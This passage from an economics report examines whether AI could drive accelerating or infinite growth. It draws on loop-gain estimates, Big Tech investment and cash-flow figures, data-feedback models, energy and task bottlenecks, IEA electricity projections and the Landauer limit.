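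Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, divides AI progress into three loops. For each loop, it estimates the probability that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated the relevant work, if people did nothing to slow it down.

| Loop | Estimated returns | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
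| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts with the historical figure of 5 and cuts it to 3 to count only human cognitive work. It then doubles the figure to 6, because better chips also allow larger and more capable models, and lowers it to 4, because the easiest improvements come first. These adjustments are large and based on little data, which may be why the chance is only 65% even though the estimate is four times the threshold.

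Chip production has the highest probability because the argument for it hardly depends on research data. If robots can build chip factories and more robots, returns are 1, as in any fully automated economy. Better robot technology then raises returns above 1, unless the growing difficulty of extracting raw materials cancels the gain. Historically, innovation has more than made up for scarcer materials.

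Forethought adds the returns of the loops together, as the network condition does when AI does all the work. It puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would produce acceleration on its own would be 96.5%. It makes sense that the 90% estimate is lower, because the loops share weaknesses. For example, all three would be weaker if more intelligence did not help much with research.

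These are probabilities of acceleration, not of a finite-time singularity. By acceleration, Forethought means that each step in capability takes less time than the last. It expects the returns to fall below 1 eventually, as progress nears physical limits. It also describes the work as a rough note and says the chance would be lower after allowing for regulation and other human obstacles.

### How much AI companies invest

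Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI computing. Their capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) was about $410 billion in 2025. In the spring of 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. By the end of October, their plans totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier.

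The next table gives the figures for that quarter in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. Most of the figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

| Company | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue | Cloud growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
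| Amazon | 75.9 | −33.5 | 46.0 | 39% |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 30.7 | 103% |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 33.2 | 48% |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | none | none |

Demand does not seem to be the constraint at present. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft spent less than it had planned because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

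### Who pays for the chips

For the economic loop to sustain itself, AI revenue has to pay for the next chips. Cloud revenue is the closest comparable measure, though it also includes ordinary storage and computing. The three cloud businesses took in about $110 billion in the quarter, while their parent companies invested $172 billion. Even if all this revenue came from AI and cost nothing to earn, it would cover only 64% of the investment.

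The true share must be much lower, because the cloud businesses also pay for electricity and staff. Amazon's and Alphabet's cloud divisions made a combined operating profit of $29 billion, less than a quarter of what the two companies invested. The divisions produced more cash than this, because operating profit is calculated after subtracting depreciation. But some of their customers are AI laboratories that pay with money from their own investors. Meta sells little computing, and its return on AI comes mainly through better-targeted advertising.

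Older businesses such as advertising, retail and office software supply most of the rest. Until recently they supplied more than enough. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in cash from their operations and invested $556.9 billion, according to calculations in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, Reuters, 2026). This was the first time in data going back to 2011 that their investment exceeded their operating cash. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

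The shortfall of $14 billion is 2.5% of the investment, but it is growing. In the latest quarter it was $31.8 billion, or 14% of the $230.4 billion the five companies invested, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft paid for all its investment from its operations. Amazon's operations paid for 56% of its investment in the quarter, and it raised $48.1 billion in long-term debt. Alphabet raised about $29 billion in debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares.

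These figures leave out some of the borrowing. Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, a summary of work by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, explains that the companies increasingly rent data centres from landlords or finance them through separate legal entities and private lenders. Suppliers have also begun to finance their customers. Meta announced plans to raise up to $97.5 billion, of which the chip maker Nvidia will provide $3 billion and its rival AMD $1 billion, according to Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026).

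Companies pay for data centres at the start and earn the money back over years, so a growing business that invests heavily can have negative cash flow for some time without being in trouble. The rating agency S&P expects six large companies to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by about 2029. But investors have become less patient. In a November survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

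In a growth model, investment funded by a company's profits is equivalent to investment funded by households buying its bonds, because both come from saved output. Either way, investment can grow faster than output only while the invested share of output is rising, and that share has a ceiling. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that AI investment by the five companies will rise from 0.6% of US output in 2022 to 2.4% in 2026, or 14% of all US private fixed investment. (The comparison is approximate because the companies also build abroad.) If their AI investment then doubled every year, it would match the 2026 total for US private fixed investment in about three years.

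After that, investment could grow only as fast as the economy, and the loop would depend on what the chips earn. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts four years and that investors require a return of 15%. A dollar of equipment must then earn about 40 cents in its first year, after running costs. The $755 billion that the five companies planned for 2026, including the part that replaces old equipment, would have to earn about $300 billion a year at first. In the year to September, the three companies' annualized cloud revenue rose by about $157 billion, before running costs. AI revenue is growing fast, but it doesn't yet repay investment on the present scale.

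### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter reverse this reasoning. They assume that the companies are not knowingly wasting money, and ask how productive AI must have become for the companies' investment to break even.

In the model, the capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. The calculation starts from the $155 billion that the five companies invested in 2022. If equipment lasts four years, spending at that rate maintains a capital stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies will invest about $2,452 billion, if estimates for 2027 are right. Some of this replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest enlarges the stock. In the model, the companies would invest this much if the desired stock, and therefore productivity in the AI sector, had risen by a factor of 2.7.

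The figure depends partly on an estimate of $1,090 billion in spending for 2027, which is the largest of the four estimates. No company had given formal guidance for that year. The same calculation for 2024 to 2026 gives a factor of about 2.0.

A jump of 2.7 in such a small sector adds about 5% to US output by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that a second and a third jump of the same size each have a 50% chance by 2030. The total gain in output is 20% with one more jump and 58% with two. They call the last case "singularity", but output stays finite in it, as does their long-run growth rate, which averages about 7% a year.

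The calculation measures managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the late 1990s, when companies built far more fibre-optic networks than customers wanted. They add that companies in a race may each invest as if they were going to win it, so their total investment exceeds what the market can repay. Managers' caution or wish to protect monopoly profits could bias the estimate the other way.

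Their model also has no loop. Jumps in productivity arrive by chance, and neither investment nor AI research makes them more likely. The investment boom since 2024 could therefore have happened even if blow-up is impossible, so rapid growth in spending is not by itself evidence of a loop gain above 1.

A better sign would be AI earnings that grow faster than the stock of equipment used to produce them. The evidence so far is crude. If equipment lasts four years, the five companies' capital stock grew by roughly half in the year to September 2026, while revenue from the three cloud businesses grew by 56%. Chips and software also improved, so the returns to the equipment alone were probably lower than these figures suggest.

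## Data as a by-product of production

AI companies have to buy chips, but they get some of their data by doing business. Each trip by a self-driving car leaves a record that can improve the software for later trips. In the earlier example with four purchased inputs, firms bought all their data. If data instead comes with output, it creates another feedback loop, in which more production yields more data and more data makes machines more productive.

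### Copying and diminishing returns

Data is nonrival, meaning that any number of firms can use the same data at once, whereas each warehouse needs its own forklifts. A firm that doubles its workforce can use its existing data to train or equip every worker, so output can double without new data. If the data grows too, output more than doubles.

In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) write a firm's output as D^η·L, where D is data and L is labour. The exponent η measures the returns to data (it is unrelated to the η in the derivation of the loop gain). They suggest a value between 0.03 and 0.10, so doubling the data raises output by only 2% to 7%.

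Each unit of output also generates a unit of data. If a firm's data equals its output, then Y = Y^η·L, which gives

Y = L^(1/(1−η))

With η = 0.1, doubling the workforce raises output by 116%. Output becomes infinite only if η is at least 1, far above the estimated value. The threshold is so high because labour is the only other input, and firms cannot produce more of it.

The loop also depends on who can use the data. If the economy grows by adding firms of the same size, and each firm uses only its own data, then no firm has more data than before and the loop stops. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data because rivals could use it to displace them.

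### People or machines in each task

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) replaces the single stock of data with a separate stock for each task, since data on financial modelling does little for a surgical robot. Every unit of a task produced, whether by people or machines, adds a unit of data on that task. A machine's productivity in the task is f·D^η, where D is the stock of data on the task, η lies between 0 and 1, and f is higher for tasks that machines learn easily.

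Firms give each task to whichever input is cheaper per unit of output. If an hour of machine time costs half as much as an hour of labour, firms use machines for every task in which they are more than half as productive as people. If tasks are ordered from easiest to hardest for machines, machines do every task up to a point called the automation boundary. This boundary depends on prices as well as technology, so people may keep a task that machines can do because the machines are more valuable in other tasks.

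Whether the boundary eventually covers every task depends on where firms put their machines. In the basic version, where data on one task is no help with another, data in an automated task grows at a speed proportional to

f^ε·D^(εη)

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose that η is 0.2 and that two equally easy tasks differ only in that one has twice as much data. If ε is 0.5, the task with more data produces only 7% more, so its data grows about half as fast in percentage terms, and the other task catches up. If ε is 5.5, it produces 114% more, and its lead widens.

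The dividing line is therefore ε = 1/η, or 5 in this example. Farboodi and colleagues prove that automation becomes complete in the long run if ε is at or below 1/η. Above it, automation remains partial if tasks differ enough in how well machines learn them, because capital concentrates in the tasks that already have the most data. Poor substitutability between tasks therefore helps automation, contrary to the usual worry about bottlenecks, because the economy has to keep producing the tasks that machines do badly, and this production supplies the data to automate them.

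The distinction disappears if data on each task helps with every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks. Automation then becomes complete for any ε, though this can still take a long time. For example, if software work mostly produces data useful for software, faster progress in software can draw machines away from the rest of the economy and delay its automation.

### Slow automation with a fixed capital stock

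The speed is easiest to see when all tasks are alike. Firms then produce the same quantity of each, and with suitable units total output is

Y = D^η·K + L

The share of tasks that people do is L/(L + D^η·K). If machines produce nine times as much as people, people do 10% of tasks. This share does not depend on the elasticity ε, because firms can always move workers and machines between tasks that are equally suited to both.

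Suppose the capital stock K is fixed. Once machines do most of the work, data grows at a speed of about K·D^η. This is the power-law equation with an exponent below 1, so data grows like a power of time, and the human share of tasks shrinks in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

With η = 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so elapsed time must grow 16-fold to halve the human share and 10,000-fold to reduce it tenfold. Farboodi and colleagues derive the same power law when tasks differ, provided ε is below 1/η. Automation moves steadily at first, while the economy's initial data still matters more than new data. In their simulation, the slowdown becomes clear when machines do about 95% of tasks.

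### Blow-up when capital accumulates

The result changes when people can invest in more machines. Capital again follows dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K, and once people do very few tasks, output is approximately D^η·K. Doubling both machines and data multiplies output by 2^(1+η), so their combined returns to scale are 1+η, which is above 1 for any positive η.

Each unit of output adds one unit of data and s units of capital. Once growth is fast enough to make depreciation negligible, capital therefore approaches s times the stock of data. Substituting K = s·D into the equation for data gives

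dD/dt = s·D^(1+η)

The exponent is above 1, so data, capital and output all reach infinity in finite time. This is Proposition 7 in *Data-Driven Automation*, where Farboodi and colleagues call the result a data-driven singularity.

The next table compares the two cases. For the last column, data initially grows by 5% a year, capital has already reached its long-run ratio to data, and depreciation is zero.

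| Returns to data, η | Capital fixed: factor by which elapsed time must grow to halve the human share | Capital accumulates: time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 520,000 | 400 years |
| 0.1 | 512 | 200 years |
| 0.2 | 16 | 100 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40 years |

The proof supports this reduced form. Even if capital shrinks at first, people's work alone adds at least L units of data a year, so data eventually passes any level. From some date onwards, s·D^η exceeds δ and capital grows. The proof then leaves out labour's contribution, which can only make output lower, and shows that K eventually stays above some fixed fraction ω of D. Data therefore grows at a rate of at least ω·D^(1+η), and blow-up follows from the comparison argument for power laws given at the start.

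The written version compares D^η with δ where it should use s·D^η, and at one point it treats L, the minimum amount of new data, as the exact amount. Neither slip matters, because D grows without bound.

The part where households choose how much to save has a larger gap. The saving rate in the proof approaches 1/((1+η)·θ), where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to a household. If η is 0.2 and θ is 2, households save about 42% of output. But with the same η and θ below 0.83, the formula gives a saving rate above 100%, which is impossible. The proposition still holds, because any constant saving rate above zero also leads to blow-up and, for such low values of θ, gives households infinite utility, which Farboodi and colleagues count as optimal.

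Workers who own no capital would gain little. In the equation Y = D^η·K + L, an extra worker adds one unit of output regardless of the amount of capital and data, so wages stay constant while output goes to infinity.

### If returns to capital are below 1

Full automation gives capital an exponent of exactly 1, as in the single-capital model, and data then only has to add something to it. If production also needs land or another fixed input, output becomes D^η·K^ζ with ζ below 1, and blow-up requires

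ζ + η > 1

With ζ at 0.95, as in the earlier example with land, the returns to data, η, must exceed 0.05, which is within the range Jones and Tonetti suggest. The comparison is rough, because their η applies to workers using data, not to machines learning from it. But it shows that ζ must be close to one if the returns to data are small. With capital's present exponent of about one third, η would have to exceed two thirds.

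The proposition also assumes that enough data can make machines arbitrarily productive in every task. If machines could never do some tasks, and those tasks were hard to replace, labour would limit output, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's case of a hundredfold ceiling.

### If data loses its value

Farboodi and colleagues assume that data never depreciates, reasoning that a system that has learned a task can always do it. This is reasonable for a task that stays the same, such as reading a standard medical scan, but much commercial data describes things that change. In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) work out how fast such data becomes obsolete.

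In their model, firms use data to predict the best way to produce, and the best way drifts over time. They measure a firm's knowledge by its precision Ω, which is 1 divided by the expected squared error of its forecast. In the simplest version of the drift, where past changes never fade, a year without new data reduces precision to

Ω/(1 + v·Ω)

where v is the variance of the yearly change. With v = 0.1, a firm with a precision of 1 loses 9% of its knowledge in a year, a firm with 10 loses half and a firm with 100 loses 91%. However much the firm knows this year, it can never carry a precision of more than 10 into the next. Accountants usually write off data over three years, like software, but Farboodi and Veldkamp think the true rate varies widely. Data on consumers' tastes may last much longer than data on share trading.

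Depreciation does not necessarily prevent blow-up. If data loses a fixed percentage of its value each year, accelerating growth eventually outpaces the loss, as long as the economy starts with enough capital and data. A similar starting condition applies to the single-capital equation when ζ is above 1.

Data about a drifting target is a harder test, because the rate of loss rises with the stock. In continuous time, the loss is v·D², and data settles near the level where this equals the inflow of D^η·K. Data then grows only like K^(1/(2−η)), and output grows like

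K^(2/(2−η))

With η = 0.2, the exponent falls from 1.2 to 1.11. The economy can still blow up if it starts with enough capital. But if land has an exponent of 0.05, the returns to data must exceed 0.10 instead of 0.05. Guaranteeing blow-up from any starting point thus requires permanent data, but constant or nearly constant returns to capital matter more.

### If data only improves prediction

A limit on what data can achieve is a much stronger objection. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, better forecasts raise the quality of a firm's goods, but a forecast error cannot fall below zero. Some of what determines quality is random, and no amount of data can predict it. In the simplest version, quality is a constant minus both the squared forecast error and this random part. If the constant is 10 and the random part is 1, quality rises from 8 at a forecast precision of 1 to 8.9 at 10 and 8.99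 at 100, but never reaches 9.

If this bounded quality replaces D^η in the output equation, a machine's productivity is bounded, and capital can grow at most exponentially. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that data can sustain growth in their model only if perfect foresight would make output infinite and if nothing relevant is truly random. They consider both conditions implausible.

A single firm can nevertheless go through a period of increasing returns. Better goods bring more sales, which bring more data, so a new firm may start slowly, sometimes at a loss, and then grow quickly before it levels off. Data can be valuable enough that firms give their products away, as they do with many apps. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that counting the data customers hand over would have raised measured US GDP by 3–6% a year between 2003 and 2018.

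Research could be an exception. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that growth can continue if data helps firms find lasting improvements, because each improvement adds to the last. They recommend measuring data used for research separately from other data. Growth could still meet other limits. In *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data* (2021), consumers' worries about privacy limit how much data contributes. In *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021), past use of data reduces the benefit of using more, so the amount each person supplies can rise quickly and then decline.

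Each kind of model could be right about a different kind of data. Even a perfect forecast of tomorrow's sales cannot make a shop infinitely productive. The limit is less obvious for data used to train a machine to do a new job, but the machine's productivity in that job may still be bounded.

### Evidence from language models

Farboodi and colleagues base their exponent on scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error, or loss, to the amount of data and the size of the model. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the part of the loss due to limited data shrinks with an exponent of about 0.28, so doubling the data cuts that part by about 18%. Getting from this estimate to D^η requires assuming that productivity is the reciprocal of the loss, perhaps raised to some power. Farboodi and colleagues call this assumption substantial, and the exponent of 0.2 in their simulations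 is illustrative.

Their version of the formula also leaves out a constant that Hoffmann and colleagues included because text is partly unpredictable. This constant made up most of the loss of the model Hoffmann's team trained, and unlimited data would have reduced the total loss by less than 10%. If productivity depended on the total loss, it would have a ceiling, as in the prediction model. But small reductions in loss can accompany large gains in ability, so scaling laws are not enough to determine whether the returns to data are bounded.

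Developers already train language models on tens of trillions of tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that training sets would reach this size between 2026 and 2032. Buying more chips will not make people write much faster. Farboodi and colleagues note that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, far faster than the supply of data.

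Companies are therefore looking for data elsewhere. They record people at work, build imitation offices where AI systems can practise, and pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples. Farboodi and colleagues expect paid examples to matter mainly at the start, until machines can do a task well enough to generate data by doing it.

In an almost fully automated economy, nearly all new data would come from machines' own work, and much of it would in effect be synthetic data, generated by AI systems. The blow-up result assumes that such data is as useful for training as records of human work. If it were only a hundredth as useful, blow-up would still occur, but later. If it were useless, the stock of useful data would grow only by the fixed amount that people produce each year. Growth would still be superexponential, but the growth rate of capital would rise too slowly for blow-up, since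 with η = 0.2 it takes 32 times as much data to double a machine's output.

AI systems can probably learn more from their own work when it can be checked. A program can test code or verify a formal proof, so AI systems can practise on these tasks and keep the successful attempts. A legal opinion or a sales call is harder to judge, and a system that learns from its own unchecked attempts may repeat its mistakes.

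## Energy and other inputs that cannot keep pace

Production generates data, but someone has to plan, pay for and build power stations. In the earlier example with four purchased inputs, holding energy fixed ruled out blow-up even in the Cobb–Douglas form, where enough of the other inputs can make up for any shortage of energy. If the other inputs are poor substitutes for energy, a fixed energy supply also puts a ceiling on output.

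### The ceiling set by a fixed input

Take the CES formula with a weight of 0.05 on energy, E, and 0.95 on all the other inputs together, X. Everything starts at 1. When ε is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term with X shrinks to zero as X grows without limit. Output then approaches

Y = 0.05^(1/ρ)·E = 20^(ε/(1−ε))·E

The following table shows output when energy stays at 1 and everything else grows.

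| Elasticity of substitution | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 10,000 | X without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 66 | 2,260 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 79 | 6,310 | infinite |
| 2 | 9.3 | 91 | 9,030 | infinite |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, output reaches 1.7 times its initial level when X doubles, and further increases in X add little. With an elasticity of 0.8, output still has a ceiling, but an economy growing at 30% a year would take 46 years to reach it. Output has no ceiling if the elasticity is 1 or more.

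The weight of 0.05 is energy's initial share of costs, which changes as energy becomes scarce. If ε is 0.5, the share doubles to 10% when output doubles, and it approaches 100% as output nears its ceiling. Energy's small share of costs today is therefore weak evidence that it will not limit growth later.

If the energy supply grows, the ceiling rises with it. Suppose energy grows at 3% a year, everything else grows at 30%, and ε is 0.5. Output growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each input's share of costs. It starts at nearly 29%, falls to 16.5% after 11 years and 4.4% after 22, and eventually approaches 3%. If energy grows at a steady rate and ε is below 1, output cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large the loop gain among the other inputs. Using energy more efficiently also raises the ceiling, because doubling the work each unit does has the same effect as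 doubling the supply.

### Weak links between tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same reasoning to tasks. In their model, output requires many tasks, and firms do each one with people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are "weak links", meaning that the scarcest one limits output.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. A review of the evidence puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks cannot be higher than this, because firms can also replace workers by automating more tasks. They also note that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen.

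Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so making it infinitely productive at everything it now does would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work that accounts for a third of output. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by less than 20% if ε is 0.3, by 50% if ε is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its present level if ε is 0.75.

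If people still had to do tasks worth 5% of costs, the formula would allow output to rise only 3.6-fold. This understates the long-run limit, because people can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Machines do 81% of tasks today by Jones and Tonetti's count, and labour earns 58% of income. With these figures, their equations give a limit of about 8.5 times present output when 5% of tasks are left to people, assuming people are equally productive at every task. Growth in the number of workers or their productivity would raise the limit further.

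### How long weak links delay acceleration

To estimate how fast automation has advanced, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several US industries and judge what fraction of each task machines did in different years. Across private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines' productivity in automated tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity in the tasks they still did. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points. If automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

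These numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true pace of automation was half the measured pace, the minimum gap for private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti mark their draft as preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times.

The next version of the model adds research, on which the economy spends a fixed share of output. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, and machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The returns to research effort are one third, as in the US estimate used earlier. In the baseline case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

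| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Strength of the loop, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long run | 19% a year | infinite around 2060 |

Φ has the same role as the loop gain γ, so growth explodes if Φ exceeds 1. Even when Φ is about 2, the explosion takes some 40 years because people still do essential tasks until then. The 2060 date comes from an economy that starts out growing at twice the actual US rate, so it is an extreme scenario and not a forecast.

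Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth slows in both columns until it depends on how fast people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes in both columns. In the private-business case, these two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend.

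The private-business economy may not be subcritical. Φ depends on capital's long-run share of income, which the draft puts at 0.36. But the draft's own formula and stated parameters give a share of 0.41, which makes Φ 1.13, and growth then eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti also offer a rough way to calculate Φ directly from the data, which gives 0.98. In that calculation, raising the elasticity between tasks from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise Φ to 1.3, and halving the automation rate would lower it to 0.57. The model is therefore better evidence that acceleration could be slow than that growth would never blow up.

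### Replies to the weak-links argument

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to bottlenecks, which economists regard as serious constraints. Some critics accept the framework but dispute the speed. In a blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critic who heard Jones speak forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. History is a poor guide to this question if AI can take over many kinds of work at once. Such a jump never occurs in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where machines improve smoothly as ideas accumulate. But the critic's forecast still requires automation to reach nearly all essential tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth cannot accelerate much until that happens. He adds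 that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm.

A stronger reply is that substitution becomes easier with time, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's own baseline. Machines there improve much faster than people, which would push capital's share of income towards zero if the elasticity between capital and labour were fixed at 0.3. But firms keep automating more tasks, and the share stays close to its present level. Capital and labour then behave roughly as they would in a Cobb–Douglas economy, with an elasticity of 1, although the elasticity between tasks is still 0.3.

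Something similar could happen with energy. Within a week, a data centre can do little about a power shortage except run its chips more slowly, which usually yields more computing per unit of energy. Over several years, its owner can replace the chips and developers can make their models smaller. Companies can also move the work to places with spare electricity. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) points out that AI labour, unlike most human labour, need not be near the people who use it.

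No estimate of the elasticity between energy and compute seems to have been published. Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates are for compute and researchers. The same uncertainty applies to other inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists high-quality data and the compute for experiments, training models and running them as possible bottlenecks, and in each case the outcome depends on how strongly the input complements the others. An elasticity of 0.2 for energy would be plausible over a year and 0.8 over several decades, but these are guesses, and the ceilings they imply differ by a factor of about 75,000.

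The other strong reply is that investment can expand the energy supply too. If doubling the investment in power stations doubles the electricity, an economy can expand energy and everything else in proportion. Constant returns then hold for any elasticity of substitution, and the ceiling disappears. If other inputs substitute poorly for energy, the economy only has to invest in energy at the right time.

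Rising costs would weaken this reply. Suppose companies use the best sites first, so that 1% more capital in the energy sector yields only 0.9% more energy. In a Cobb–Douglas economy where energy has an exponent of 0.05 and everything else grows with investment, returns to capital, ζ, would be 0.995, which is almost constant. If ε is below 1, energy eventually limits output, and ζ falls to 0.9 despite energy's small weight.

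### Electricity for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used figures on data centres' electricity consumption. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites the agency's 2025 report, which estimated consumption at 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024 and projected 945 TWh for 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports consumption of 485 TWh in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh for 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption would therefore grow by 14% a year from 2025 to 2030.

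AI accounts for much of the increase. Data centres built mainly for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the IEA expects their consumption to triple by 2030. Electricity use by all data centres grew by 17%, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

Worldwide, electricity supply is growing by far more than data centres need. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable sources will supply about 1,000 TWh more each year than the year before, over 600 TWh of it from solar panels. Data centres will need about 93 TWh more each year, less than a tenth of the increase from renewables. Their owners do not lack money either. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

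Data center developers lack power where and when they need it. Grid connections are slow, so developers in the United States plan to generate electricity on site from natural gas. Satellite images show that about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. On-site capacity has to be 30% to 70% larger than demand to be reliable. Gas turbines are also in short supply, because orders rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA doubts that generating on site is always faster than waiting for the grid. It also expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027.

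The IEA concludes that these bottlenecks make the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment to relieve them could push demand above its central projection after 2030. This pattern fits an input whose supply is almost fixed for a few years but can be expanded through investment over a decade. Construction time then matters more than the total energy available.

Local rises in electricity prices are poor evidence of a general energy limit. A new data centre can raise prices where supply is tight, because the system needs new power stations and lines, but it can lower them where there is spare capacity by spreading fixed costs over more customers. Operators also often ask for larger connections than they need at first, so utilities may build for demand that arrives late or never.

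The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If every internet search were a simple AI text query, they would together use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' consumption. But generating video, or having an AI agent carry out a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same in 2025, 50% more electricity and a tenfold gain in efficiency would have allowed about 15 times as much AI work. Much of the gain went into more demanding tasks instead.

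### The minimum energy of a computation

If efficiency could improve for ever, a fixed supply of energy would not limit the amount of computing. Physics sets a limit for ordinary computers, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A bit of memory can be in either of two states. Erasing it puts it in one particular state whatever it held before, which reduces the memory's entropy by k·ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, the computer must therefore give off heat of at least

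k·T·ln 2

At 300 K, a little above room temperature, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per erased bit.

Current chips use far more energy than this minimum, though *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* notes that the gap has been narrowing. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 700 watts. It therefore uses 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. The real gap is smaller because each operation erases many bits. If an operation erases a thousand bits, the H100 uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient, particularly with less precise numbers.

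Exponential growth can close gaps of this size quickly. By the estimate cited earlier, AI computing power doubles every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The IEA expects the electricity used by AI data centres to grow by about 25% a year. For both to hold, computing per joule would have to improve 2.6-fold a year. That pace would close a 240,000-fold gap in 13 years and a 240-million-fold gap in 20. Ordinary chips would probably stop improving before then, because transistors need signals well above thermal noise to work reliably.

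Computers that never erase information could in principle use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit, although nobody has built a practical one on a large scale. Better software can also complete a task with fewer operations, and Landauer's limit does not set a minimum number. Cooling the chips does not help on Earth, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

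Once both hardware and software approach their limits, the amount of AI work can grow only as fast as the supply of energy.

### Exponential demand and finite stocks

Energy supplies are also finite, and exponential growth uses up even enormous ones quickly. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) combines simple algebra with a system-dynamics simulation, which tracks stocks and the flows between them. Nachtrieb and Smith warn that AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3% to 15% a year, in which case expansion that would have taken thousands of years would take decades.

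The main result is easy to derive. Suppose a stock would last R years at the present rate of use, but use grows at a rate g. Adding up consumption over time and setting the total equal to the stock gives

T = ln(1 + g·R)/g

| How long the stock would last at present use | With 3% growth | With 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 114 years | 33 years |
| 1 million years | 344 years | 79 years |
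| 1 billion years | 574 years | 126 years |

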